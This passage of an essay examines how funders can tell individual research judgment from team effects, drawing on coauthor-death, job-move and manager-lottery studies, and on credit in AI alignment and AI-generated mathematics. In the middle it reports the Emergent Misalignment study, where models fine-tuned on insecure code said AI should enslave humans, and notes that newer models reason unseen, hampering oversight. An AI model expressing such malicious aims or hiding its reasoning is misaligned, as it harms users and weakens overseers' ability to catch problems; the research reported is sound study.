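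The loss was also greater the longer the partners had known each other professionally. If a pair had first applied for a patent together four years earlier than average, the loss was roughly twice the average, and each further year added about the same amount. Surviving inventors in places with many similar inventors found new partners sooner, but their earnings and patents fell just as much. Jaravel and his coauthors infer that the partners had built up team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only with particular colleagues. If the main difficulty were finding a compatible partner, a new partner should have made up most of the loss.

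The patent counts support this. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% in total, but by only 3% when the researchers excluded patents coinvented with the deceased, so most of the loss was joint work that could no longer happen. That fits a loss of team-specific knowledge. For the eminent scientists' coauthors, the corresponding figures were 8% and 5%. More of their loss was in work the star had not taken part in, which fits a loss of ideas.

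The two kinds of loss can occur together. Among the inventors, the effect was much larger when the deceased was in the top 2% by citations, and was not significant when the deceased had earned less than the survivor. But survivors also lost when the deceased was their equal, which advice from a senior person to a junior one cannot explain.

In teams of three, the loss was 15% to 30% larger when the person who died had brought the other two together after working separately with each. Jaravel and colleagues think the group's trust depended on this person. Such a person can be very hard to replace even if they chose none of the group's questions well, so a team's decline after a departure does not prove that it lost its best judge of problems.

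Jaravel and colleagues compare their results with Fabian Waldinger's research on the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists. Waldinger found that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Since losing an average coauthor can cause a decline this large, a similar decline does not by itself show that the departed coauthor was exceptional.

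### Can people take their performance with them?

Studies of people who move can show how they perform elsewhere, which studies of deaths cannot. The best-known evidence on portability, meaning how far performance survives a move, comes from finance. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, followed analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996 and found that star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years afterward.

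According to the journal version of *Can They Take It With Them?*, performance declined most among analysts who moved to firms with weaker capabilities and among those who moved without their teammates. Analysts who went to an equally capable firm did worse for only two years. Those who joined a better firm or brought teammates along had no significant decline. In *Chasing Stars*, Groysberg concludes that the analysts' earlier success had depended heavily on their former firms.

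Stars' performance tends to decline even if they don't move, because luck helped to make them stars. Luck alone would not explain why results differ so much between kinds of move, but selection might. A strong firm may be better at telling which stars are good, and analysts who can persuade their teammates to follow them may be better analysts than those who can't. So the new firm and the old teammates probably helped less than the pattern suggests.

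Bankruptcy removes some of this selection, since employees rarely choose when their company fails. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors who had relied on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employers went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. But they still chose whether to stay together, and the teams that worked best had the most reason to.

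If research works similarly, a researcher who leaves a large, well-equipped group to work alone on a fellowship faces both of the conditions under which the analysts did worst. A few disappointing years after such a move would be weak evidence of poor taste, because the researcher may be choosing questions as well as ever but have nobody to build the experiments.

### Replacing a star on paper

Mindruta, Bercovitz and colleagues (2024), in *Stars in Their Constellations*, compared stars with their teams without needing anyone to leave. They used 555 invention disclosures, the legal documents in which researchers report new inventions to their university. People are less likely to add a name as a favour on these documents than on papers. The disclosures came from one American university between 1988 and 1999 and named 1,003 scientists. Thirty of them were stars, meaning that they led teams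 and were among the most cited 5% of researchers worldwide.

The researchers modelled which stars and collaborators suit each other, then calculated how much each project would lose if the second-best available match replaced either the star or the rest of the team. In Mindruta's own summary, *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?* (2024), the star was harder to replace in 14.3% of collaborations and the team in 9.5%. In the remaining three-quarters, neither dominated.

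I think the figures show that the star's contribution is fairly large, though Mindruta describes it as surprisingly small. If one person is about as hard to replace as everyone else on the project combined, that person is contributing far more than an equal share. The star's contribution also exceeded the rest of the team's more often than the reverse.

The data cover only 30 stars from one university, so neither reading can be very firm. The replacements are also imaginary, and the model estimates their value partly from whom scientists chose to work with. If people want to work with a professor because of the professor's fame, the model may overestimate how good a match they are. The data leave out every collaboration that failed to produce an invention, including those in which a star chose a bad problem.

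### Assigning managers by lot

The cleanest way to separate a person's effect from a team's is to repeatedly reassign people to teams at random. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026), in *How do you identify a good manager?*, did this with 555 people in a laboratory at the University of Essex. Each of the 186 managers led four different teams in turn, each with two randomly assigned workers.

Before the teams met, everyone took individual tests of numerical, spatial and analytical reasoning. The teams then had eight minutes to solve problems of all three kinds. They earned one point for each correct answer and lost half a point for each wrong one, but a team's final score was its lowest score among the three kinds. A team with 20 points in two kinds and 5 in the third scored 5.

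The manager decided who worked on what, could change this at any time, and also solved problems. Only the manager could see the team's overall score, but the screen did not show which kind of problem was limiting it. Workers could see the score for the kind they were working on, so the manager had to keep asking them for it. Workers earned a fixed amount however well the team did, so managers had to motivate them without money.

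Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from its members' individual test results and found that some managers' teams consistently beat the prediction. A manager one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03), enough to lift a team from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The researchers also estimated each manager's effect from three rounds and found that it predicted the team's score in the fourth.

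This is much better evidence than a publication record because the managers could not choose promising teams, their teammates' measured ability could not explain the result, and everyone did the same task. The result is still not completely secure. When the researchers used only the managers they had chosen at random, which halved the sample, the estimate was 0.18 and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.19).

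Four teams are also too few to judge any one manager. The individual test results explain roughly 12% of the variation in team scores, and lasting differences between managers explain about 5% (0.22 squared). The other 83% changes from one team to the next. Averaging over four teams cuts that to about 21%, still four times the managers' 5%. So only about a fifth of the variation in managers' average results reflects lasting differences between them. Each manager would need about 17 teams to raise that share to half.

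### Who turned out to be good at it?

Everyone in the experiment rated how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In about half the sessions, the experimenters gave the job to those who wanted it most, and in the rest they drew lots. Teams whose managers had wanted the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for other differences.

The evidence that people who want to manage are worse at it is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 lower to 0.02 higher, and it is probably too narrow, because the researchers randomised whole sessions but, in the 2025 draft, calculated the uncertainty as if each team were separate. It is safer to conclude that wanting to lead is not a sign of being good at it. People who wanted the job were also more likely to overrate their own performance. Among those who got the job because they wanted it,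 the people who rated their social skills highest tended to be worse at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes.

Two tests predicted success among the managers chosen by lot. One measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The other, the Assignment Game, measured how well people allocate limited resources, for example by matching workers to tasks. Their correlations with managers' performance were 0.22 and 0.23, but the true relationships could be considerably stronger because the measure of performance is so noisy. Age, gender, work experience and personality did not clearly predict success in this group.

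Good managers were more likely to give each person the right task at the start, and about half as likely to leave someone working on problems that could no longer raise the team's score. Their workers solved problems faster. Task assignment explained about 15% of the variation in managers' estimated effects, and motivation explained about the same. So even in this tightly controlled experiment, a manager's effect reflects much more than good judgment.

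To see whether their results held outside the laboratory, Weidmann and colleagues studied a South American retailer with 500 grocery stores. Its headquarters regularly moved managers between stores, mainly to develop their skills. Using 28 months of sales data, they estimated that a manager one standard deviation above average increased a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year.

That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used sales both to decide which managers were better than their predecessors and to measure the effect of those managers' arrival. If a store's sales happened to rise soon after a manager came, that luck would make the manager look better and also inflate the estimated effect. Headquarters also did not assign managers at random, and only 12.9% of the 225 managers in the survey had worked in more than one store.

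The test results avoid the first problem because the managers' scores did not depend on sales. Among 94 managers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the Assignment Game had manager effects 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. Fluid intelligence had been almost as good a predictor as the game in the laboratory, but it did not predict manager effects in the stores.

The laboratory managers' later careers are weaker evidence. The researchers could follow 73 of them on LinkedIn, and those who had done one standard deviation better in the experiment received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. That relationship is surprisingly strong for such a noisy measure and small group, and promotions partly reflect who gets credit for joint work.

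### From eight minutes to several years

The Essex experiment involved nothing like strategic taste, the most important part of research taste. The experimenters chose the problems and fixed the scoring, so no manager could decide that spatial puzzles were a waste of time and propose something better. Noticing which score was holding the team back is a little like tactical taste.

Random assignment would also take too long in research. If a project lasts two years, leading 17 teams one after another would take 34 years. Weidmann and colleagues suggest speeding up such tests by having candidates lead teams of AI agents, and report that this gives results very similar to those with human teams. This works for puzzles with known answers, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good one.

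Constantly changing teams would also hide what a person builds with particular colleagues. Jaravel and colleagues found that partnerships become more valuable over many years, and a team that meets for 15 minutes has no time to build one. Someone who is unremarkable among strangers but gets excellent work out of the same three colleagues for a decade would look mediocre in an experiment that measures only what a person brings to any team.

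Ordinary job moves do test people on real research, but the results appear slowly and are easy to misread. Papers a scientist publishes in the first year or two after a move often report work from the old group, so they are weak evidence of the scientist's research choices without it. In the study of eminent scientists, the coauthors' decline became statistically significant only three or four years after the scientist's death. A funder who compares output just before and just after a move, including a move between AI labs, may be comparing two sets of results from the same team.

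After researchers change teams, their choices are visible sooner than their results. Suppose the student who noticed the crucial pattern in the misleading safety test joins a group that dislikes arguing about strange results. If the student again pursues an anomaly that the new colleagues wanted to ignore, and it again turns out to matter, the old group's culture is a much less likely explanation for both successes.

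In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, someone with one success had a 36% chance of having excellent taste. A second success would raise that to about 74% if it were independent of the first. A success with new colleagues on a new topic is much closer to being independent than another success with the old group, though the researcher may have chosen the new group because it was likely to succeed.

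## How visible is individual judgment in alignment research at large labs?

A large AI lab decides which alignment projects get staff and computing power, and outsiders usually hear about a project only if the lab publishes it. Some labs publish unusually detailed contribution statements, which tend to show who built the software, who ran the experiments and sometimes who led, but rarely who decided the question was worth asking.

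### What the papers record

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which reports a search for understandable parts inside a small language model at Anthropic, has 24 authors and a long contribution statement. Anthropic's 2025 study of the "biology" of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which examined how the model plans rhymes and adds numbers, has 27 authors and a contribution statement with headings for methods, tools, case studies and leadership. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a much smaller Anthropic project, an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

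At OpenAI, ten researchers published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* in 2023. One of them, Nick Cammarata, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he started the project. At Google DeepMind, eight researchers explained a change in their team's direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda led that team. Outside the big companies, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has eight authors (listed in Willison 2025), two of whom have publicly described how the work began.

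| Work | Authors | A record of roles | Who had the idea | Who chose the direction | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (Anthropic) | 24 | Contribution statement | Bricken, for proposing the method | Olah, for "general research guidance" | Hume, then Henighan |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku study (Anthropic) | 27 | Contribution statement | Heading for developing the method | No heading | Heading for support and leadership |
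| Ayonrinde and Lindsey (Anthropic) | 2 | Text of the update | Not named | Not named | Ayonrinde |
| Neuron explanations (OpenAI) | 10 | Cammarata's essay | Cammarata, who recalls starting it | Not named | Not named |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind) | 8 | Joint post | The team | The team | Nanda, as head of the team |
| *Emergent Misalignment* (Truthful AI and others) | 8 | Interviews and posts | "We" | "We" | Not named |

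The choice of direction is the hardest to trace. "General research guidance" could mean that Chris Olah picked the problem, or that he commented on drafts and plans. The most informative entry is for Trenton Bricken, who "initially implemented and advocated for" the method the team ended up using. Advocating for a method implies that colleagues needed persuading, so this is better evidence of judgment than a label such as "conceptualization".

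Readers who skip the statement would get a misleading picture. Bricken and colleagues put asterisks beside five core contributors, but not beside Tom Henighan, who led the project, or Olah, the corresponding author. Even the number of authors is uncertain, because the citation they supply for other researchers has 25 names. The problem is worse for the Google DeepMind post, whose citation data on the forum LessWrong name only Lewis Smith, the last of eight listed authors. Software that relied on those data would give Smith all the credit.

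The Anthropic statement records a decision to abandon an approach, which published work usually leaves out. The team had hoped to train models whose neurons would be understandable from the start. Brian Chen produced models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, and showed that individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. The statement credits Chen's experiments and counterexamples with persuading the others that the approach was less promising. This work may have saved the team a lot of effort. Without the statement, a funder would know Chen mainly as the fourth of 24 names.

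### Who noticed emergent misalignment?

*Emergent Misalignment* began with an unexpected observation, so it is a good test of whether outsiders can find out who noticed what. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their coauthors trained language models on 6,000 examples in which a request for code was answered with insecure code that was not labelled as such. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans.

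Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that Evans started, were studying whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. A model trained on risky choices described itself as "bold". They then trained a model on insecure code, and it rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. When they asked it to rate its alignment, it gave itself 40. Evans recalls that they then thought it might really be misaligned.

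Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist who became one of the coauthors. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and got the alarming answers.

The group therefore made at least three good decisions: it asked the model about its alignment, took the low score seriously, and continued after the model refused to explain napalm. The last may have been the most important, because the refusal made the model look safe and another team might have stopped there. But the public accounts don't attribute any of these decisions to one person. Betley's explanation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, uses "we" throughout. The only suggestion credited to a named person is the napalm question, which did not reveal the problem.

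That question was still sensible. The refusal was an early sign that the model differed from a "jailbroken" model, which is trained to comply with harmful requests. The researchers later compared the two directly and found that the insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often.

Betley called the discovery "totally accidental", which describes the first observation but not the experiments that followed. The researchers found, for example, that the broader misbehaviour disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not just its flaws. Designing that comparison took tactical taste, but neither account mentions who thought of it.

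After publication, some people claimed that they had expected the result. Evans could answer them because the team had already surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Those researchers rated a long list of possible outcomes, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious beforehand. It is weaker evidence that the decision to look was unusual, since asking a model a few more questions takes little effort, and many researchers who saw a score of 40 might have done the same.

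### Two groups, one method

The history of sparse autoencoders is better documented, because two groups published similar results within weeks of each other and described how their work was connected. Both wanted to solve the problem that a single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

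A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those concepts. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, it takes a list of activations *x* from the language model and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc.

Here *c* holds the strength of each candidate concept, or feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

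‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from only a few of them. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

Anthropic researchers had proposed dictionary learning, this general family of methods, as one of three possible approaches in a 2022 paper on superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, were the ones who concentrated on sparse autoencoders. They built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, so they could check the answers, and found that a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they say they were slightly surprised that it worked. Their results on a real language model were much less clear,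 and they published early so that others could build on them.

They then had little time to continue, as Sharkey explained in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who also publishes as Logan Riggs, reproduced part of the work. The post *Replication* released code for the artificial-data experiment because Conjecture's code was proprietary. Smith then found understandable features in a small language model, and Cunningham tested such features with the OpenAI method that Cammarata had started. In that method, one AI model describes when a feature is active, another uses the description to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

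Cunningham, Smith, Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey published their paper in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October. They called the other work a "parallel investigation" and credited Sharkey's group for focusing on the approach, which Anthropic had been exploring as one of several.

The two groups worked in parallel but not independently. Bricken had commented on the Conjecture report before its release and had replicated its results at Anthropic. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, gave feedback on the outside group's paper, and four members of the outside group commented on Anthropic's. Both groups had also started from Anthropic's 2022 paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of anyone's good judgment than two separate discoveries would be, because people who read the same papers and talk to each other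 may reach the same idea without unusual taste.

The overlap also makes each person look more replaceable. If Bricken had never argued for sparse autoencoders, the outside group would probably still have shown that the method finds understandable features in language models. If Cunningham had worked on something else, Anthropic's version would still have appeared a few weeks later. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge have the strongest claim to choosing the method, and they left most of the later work to others.

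The two papers still differed in scale and method. Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million lists of activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The Anthropic group used 8 billion, at least 160 times as many, and found that more data made the features clearer. The outside group had mixed success with the layers that Anthropic studied, because many of its features never became active. Bricken and Adly Templeton dealt with a similar problem by periodically resetting the inactive units. The outside group had not duplicated this tactical contribution, and the statement names the people responsible for it. The 8 billion examples, by contrast, reflect Anthropic's budget as well as its researchers' choices.

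The outside group's records are less detailed. Its 2023 preprint lists Cunningham first and marks Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs as equal contributors. The conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists Huben first, although the preprint did not mark Huben as an equal contributor. There may be a good reason for the change, but a funder who read only the preprint would form a different impression of who led than one who read only the conference version.

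Some funders had already backed members of this group. Riggs had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, both of which fund work on AI risk. Cunningham credited help from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. These look like successful choices, but we can't tell how good the funders were at choosing without looking at everyone else they supported at the time.

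Cunningham was later listed as an author on Anthropic papers, including the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, which has 27 authors. This shows that Anthropic valued the work, but the lab was not an impartial judge. It had also bet on sparse autoencoders, so it had strong reason to see the same choice as a sign of good taste.

### Was it a good choice?

Bricken and colleagues had no reliable way to tell whether the method was working, and described themselves as "wandering in the dark" because they had found no satisfactory measure of a good feature. They did have encouraging evidence. When they trained two language models from different random starting points, the typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Nanda, then an outside commentator, replicated the main results on another small model.

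The outside group had openly reported the method's weaknesses. When they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40 because the reconstruction had lost a good deal of the information the model used. In the last layer, the features were barely easier to interpret than those from simpler methods.

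Later work raised more serious doubts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained language models and models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so a good score can't on its own show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The Anthropic statement records another useful decision by Templeton, who had anticipated a version of this worry and built models with shuffled weights for comparison. *Position* (2025) still recommends sparse autoencoders, but for the narrower purpose of discovering unknown concepts.

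In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers had needed autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model serve one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

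The debate isn't over. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that keeping only the most active 8% or so of the relevant neurons in one model raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in one family, but the number they needed per word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. How readable larger models are depends on whether one cares about the share or the number.

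If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, sparse autoencoders were partly a detour, but choosing them in 2023 didn't necessarily show poor taste. It was reasonable to look for something other than neurons, because the median neuron in the Anthropic group's model had scored 0 on their own 14-point interpretability scale, and the OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The better results of 2026 come from newer models and better tools.

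Good taste also includes doubting evidence that everyone else accepts, and Cammarata's essay is an unusually candid example. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and "the only one I ever saw". A funder assessing Cammarata in 2021 might have counted the circuit as a well-spotted anomaly, while one in 2026 might count it as a mistake but give Cammarata credit for going back to check.

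### Decisions outsiders don't see

The contribution statements contain almost no information about who gave a project its people and computers. The Claude 3.5 Haiku study has 27 authors, who thank the teams that trained the model, ran the computing cluster and handled security, and say the work depended on those teams. Somebody at Anthropic decided to put these resources into interpretability rather than another line of safety research. That may have been the most consequential judgment in the project, and the person who made it is not necessarily an author.

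Rejected proposals are even harder to see, because only someone inside the lab could list them. Suppose the head of a lab's safety team approves 5 of 20 proposals and 3 of the 5 succeed. Outsiders see a 60% success rate and may conclude that the leader has excellent taste. But if 9 of the 15 rejected proposals would also have succeeded, the leader did no better than choosing at random, and the credit belongs to the people who wrote the proposals.

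Labs also leave much of their finished work unpublished. Anthropic's interpretability team explains in the introduction to *Circuits Updates* that it posts some minor results informally because it will probably never write papers about them. These posts show more of the team's thinking, but a funder who counts papers would miss them. Commercial secrecy is a more troublesome reason for not publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

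Rules that restrict or delay publication affect some researchers' records more than others'. Two researchers may have equally good judgment, but if one studies a technique that could give competitors an advantage and the other studies small public models, the second will have more published work. An embargo also lengthens the period after a job change when a researcher's new papers still report work done for the old employer.

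Teams sometimes explain their changes of direction, which gives outsiders a better chance to assess the reasoning. The Google DeepMind researchers wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that matter more directly for making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that this is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading what they write.

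Outsiders can check whether these reasons hold up, but both explanations describe decisions by teams. A junior researcher may have argued for the change for two years before anyone agreed. We also can't treat the two shifts as independent confirmation that the new direction is right, because the teams read each other's work and share some people. Callum McDougall, for example, is an author of both the Claude 3.5 Haiku study and the Google DeepMind post.

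### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His statement gives outsiders rare information about how a lab allocates resources, although it comes from one side of a disagreement.

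Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead alignment research. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. John Schulman, who had taken over alignment work at OpenAI after Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left in February 2025.

At OpenAI, Leike and Collin Burns worked on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a weak model's labels could train a stronger one. At Anthropic, both co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which tried to draw out what a model knows without any human labels. Both papers address much the same problem of how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors, which suggests a lasting research interest that did not depend on OpenAI. But because Leike and Burns both moved, the second paper can't show which of them was responsible for continuing the work, and its other authors may have shaped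 it more than either did.

OpenAI's later work is also a poor guide to what the company lost when Sutskever and Leike left. In June 2025, a year after the team ended, OpenAI researchers published an influential explanation of emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine, their work suggests that models learn various personas in early training, and that training on insecure code strengthens a misaligned one. OpenAI could still produce notable alignment research without the two men, but nobody knows whether it would have produced more or better research if they had stayed.

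These moves differ from the sudden deaths and random assignments that make other studies convincing. People left OpenAI during a dispute, chose where to go, and in some cases went to the same place as former colleagues. Their new employers had different models, budgets and publishing rules. Sutskever's company is an extreme case because it publishes so little that outsiders have almost nothing to compare with earlier work.

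A well-resourced lab can also make success less informative about a researcher's taste. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, a single success raised the chance of excellent taste from 10% to 36%. Suppose a rich lab with strong colleagues raises the success rate to 60% for people with excellent taste and 40% for everyone else. A success there would raise the chance from 10% to only about 14%. If a handful of researchers do well after moving to such a lab, their results alone are little reason to think they all have excellent taste.

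## Whose judgment is it when an AI system did part of the research?

When an AI model finds a proof or runs a set of experiments, people may still have made the most important decisions. Before the model starts, somebody chooses the problem and may suggest a way to attack it. Afterwards, somebody has to pick the promising answers out of a large amount of output and judge which of them matter. Models can now make some of these decisions too, so a funder trying to work out who made each one has to consider the model as well as the people.

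The best-documented cases from 2026 come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Software can check proofs in these fields, so people have argued mainly about credit.

### An idea in a student's notes

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give faster algorithms for two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n sum to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of failed attempts to lower either exponent, researchers had adopted the hypotheses that it couldn't be done and built a large body of theory on them. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which makes little practical difference but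 refutes both hypotheses.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams say on their paper's first page that Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and that they then worked to understand, simplify and extend it.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams later described how close she had come to finding it herself. In 2019, three other researchers had proposed conjectures about the limits of matrix calculations. She was convinced they were false and had a plan for refuting them. Fast methods for multiplying matrices compute every entry of the answer. Someone who needs only a few entries might be able to skip the steps needed only for the others, but whether this saves enough time depends on the algebraic identity behind the method.

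She tried the plan with one well-known identity, and it failed. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal tried a few more, which also failed, and wrote up the attempts in notes that no one had touched since March 2023. By her account, Claude used exactly the same plan with an identity from a 1982 paper by Coppersmith, and it worked.

To find out how useful the notes were, she gave them to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and the 2019 conjectures, and told the models not to use the internet. In her first prompt, she asked them to refute the conjectures. In her second, she asked for a fast algorithm for a related problem about triangles in networks. Earlier researchers had shown that such an algorithm would also speed up 3SUM and APSP. Both models completed both tasks, Fable in about 50 minutes and Opus in about 72. She then asked for the refutation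 again without giving them the notes.

| What the models received, besides the conjectures | Attempts | Refutations |
|---|---|---|
| Akmal's notes and Coppersmith's paper | 2 | 2 |
| Coppersmith's paper only | 6 | 0 |
| Akmal's notes only | 0 | – |

If the notes made no difference, the chance that both successes would come from the two attempts with notes would be only 1 in 28. The notes very probably helped, although eight attempts is a small sample.

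It is less clear that she and Akmal were only two prompts away from the result. When she wrote the prompts, she had already read Claude's proof, so she knew that Coppersmith's paper contained an identity that worked. She points out that they had known this paper all along, but they also knew many others, and she did not try the notes without it. Still, the first prompt took less than half an hour, so trying it with 20 plausible papers would have taken about nine hours at most. Her claim may therefore be only a little too strong.

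### Having the idea and carrying it through

The notes are good evidence that Vassilevska Williams and Akmal had the idea before Claude did, but not that Claude got it from them. The notes were unpublished, and a person and a model that have drawn on the same papers can have the same idea. Vassilevska Williams makes a broader claim, that Claude could find the proof only because of the field's accumulated work and intuitions. That is plausible, but the same is true of most human proofs, so it doesn't single anyone out.

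Whether the idea reached Claude hardly matters to a funder. She doubted conjectures that other experts had proposed, and her plan for refuting them worked. This is good evidence of strategic taste even if her plan contributed nothing to Claude's proof. The evidence would be better if we knew how many other plans she had suggested to students over the years and how many led nowhere. Akmal also deserves a funder's attention for believing in the plan and testing it further, but is not one of the paper's two authors.

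Neither of them carried the idea through. Vassilevska Williams admits that none of the people who were close pushed hard enough, and that a machine did. Giving up may have been a mistake, but researchers have more ideas than time, and it is usually sensible to drop a plan that has failed several times. Persisting takes much less time when a model can test a plan in half an hour, so having a plan worth testing becomes a larger part of what a person adds.

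Her expertise also mattered for recognising what the result meant. In a third prompt, she asked the public models whether their new algorithm refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Both answered that it did, but expressed doubt because the conclusion was so surprising, whereas she already knew that it followed.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) suggests that readers subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit the person with what is left, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. By this rule, the plan in Akmal's notes counts but the calculations do not, because the public models could do them but failed six times without the plan.

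The answer changes as the tools improve. Anthropic's internal model arrived at the same plan, so once models that strong are standard, Guo's rule may leave almost nothing to credit to the person. Like D, who would have given B and C another direction if A had not been there, the model makes the person more replaceable without making their judgment any worse. A funder who wants evidence of taste should therefore subtract only what tools could do when the person made the choice, and in 2023 tools could do very little of this work. Predicting what someone will add next year is different because next year's models may also choose problems, depending on how well they can judge research proposals.

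### Who signs the paper?

Researchers have not agreed on how to credit work that a model did. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. A funder that backs people rather than projects would miss different information under each practice.

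In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, listing itself as the only author. An anonymous blogger at *just a tourist* objected that the people who chose the problem, wrote the prompt and decided to publish are not named anywhere. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness.

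That is a reasonable argument about the proofs, but it doesn't cover the choice of problems. The company presents the ten results as a selection. Outsiders can't tell from ten successes how many other problems the model tried, or whether anyone had a good sense of which ones it could solve.

Anthropic's practice obscures the same people with a different name. In October 2026, both companies announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how quickly a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. According to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026), Claude is the only named author of Anthropic's paper, and the company describes the central algorithm there as found with no human intervention. Models also did much of the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*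 (2026) quotes the paper's statement that AI models wrote the formal proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it.

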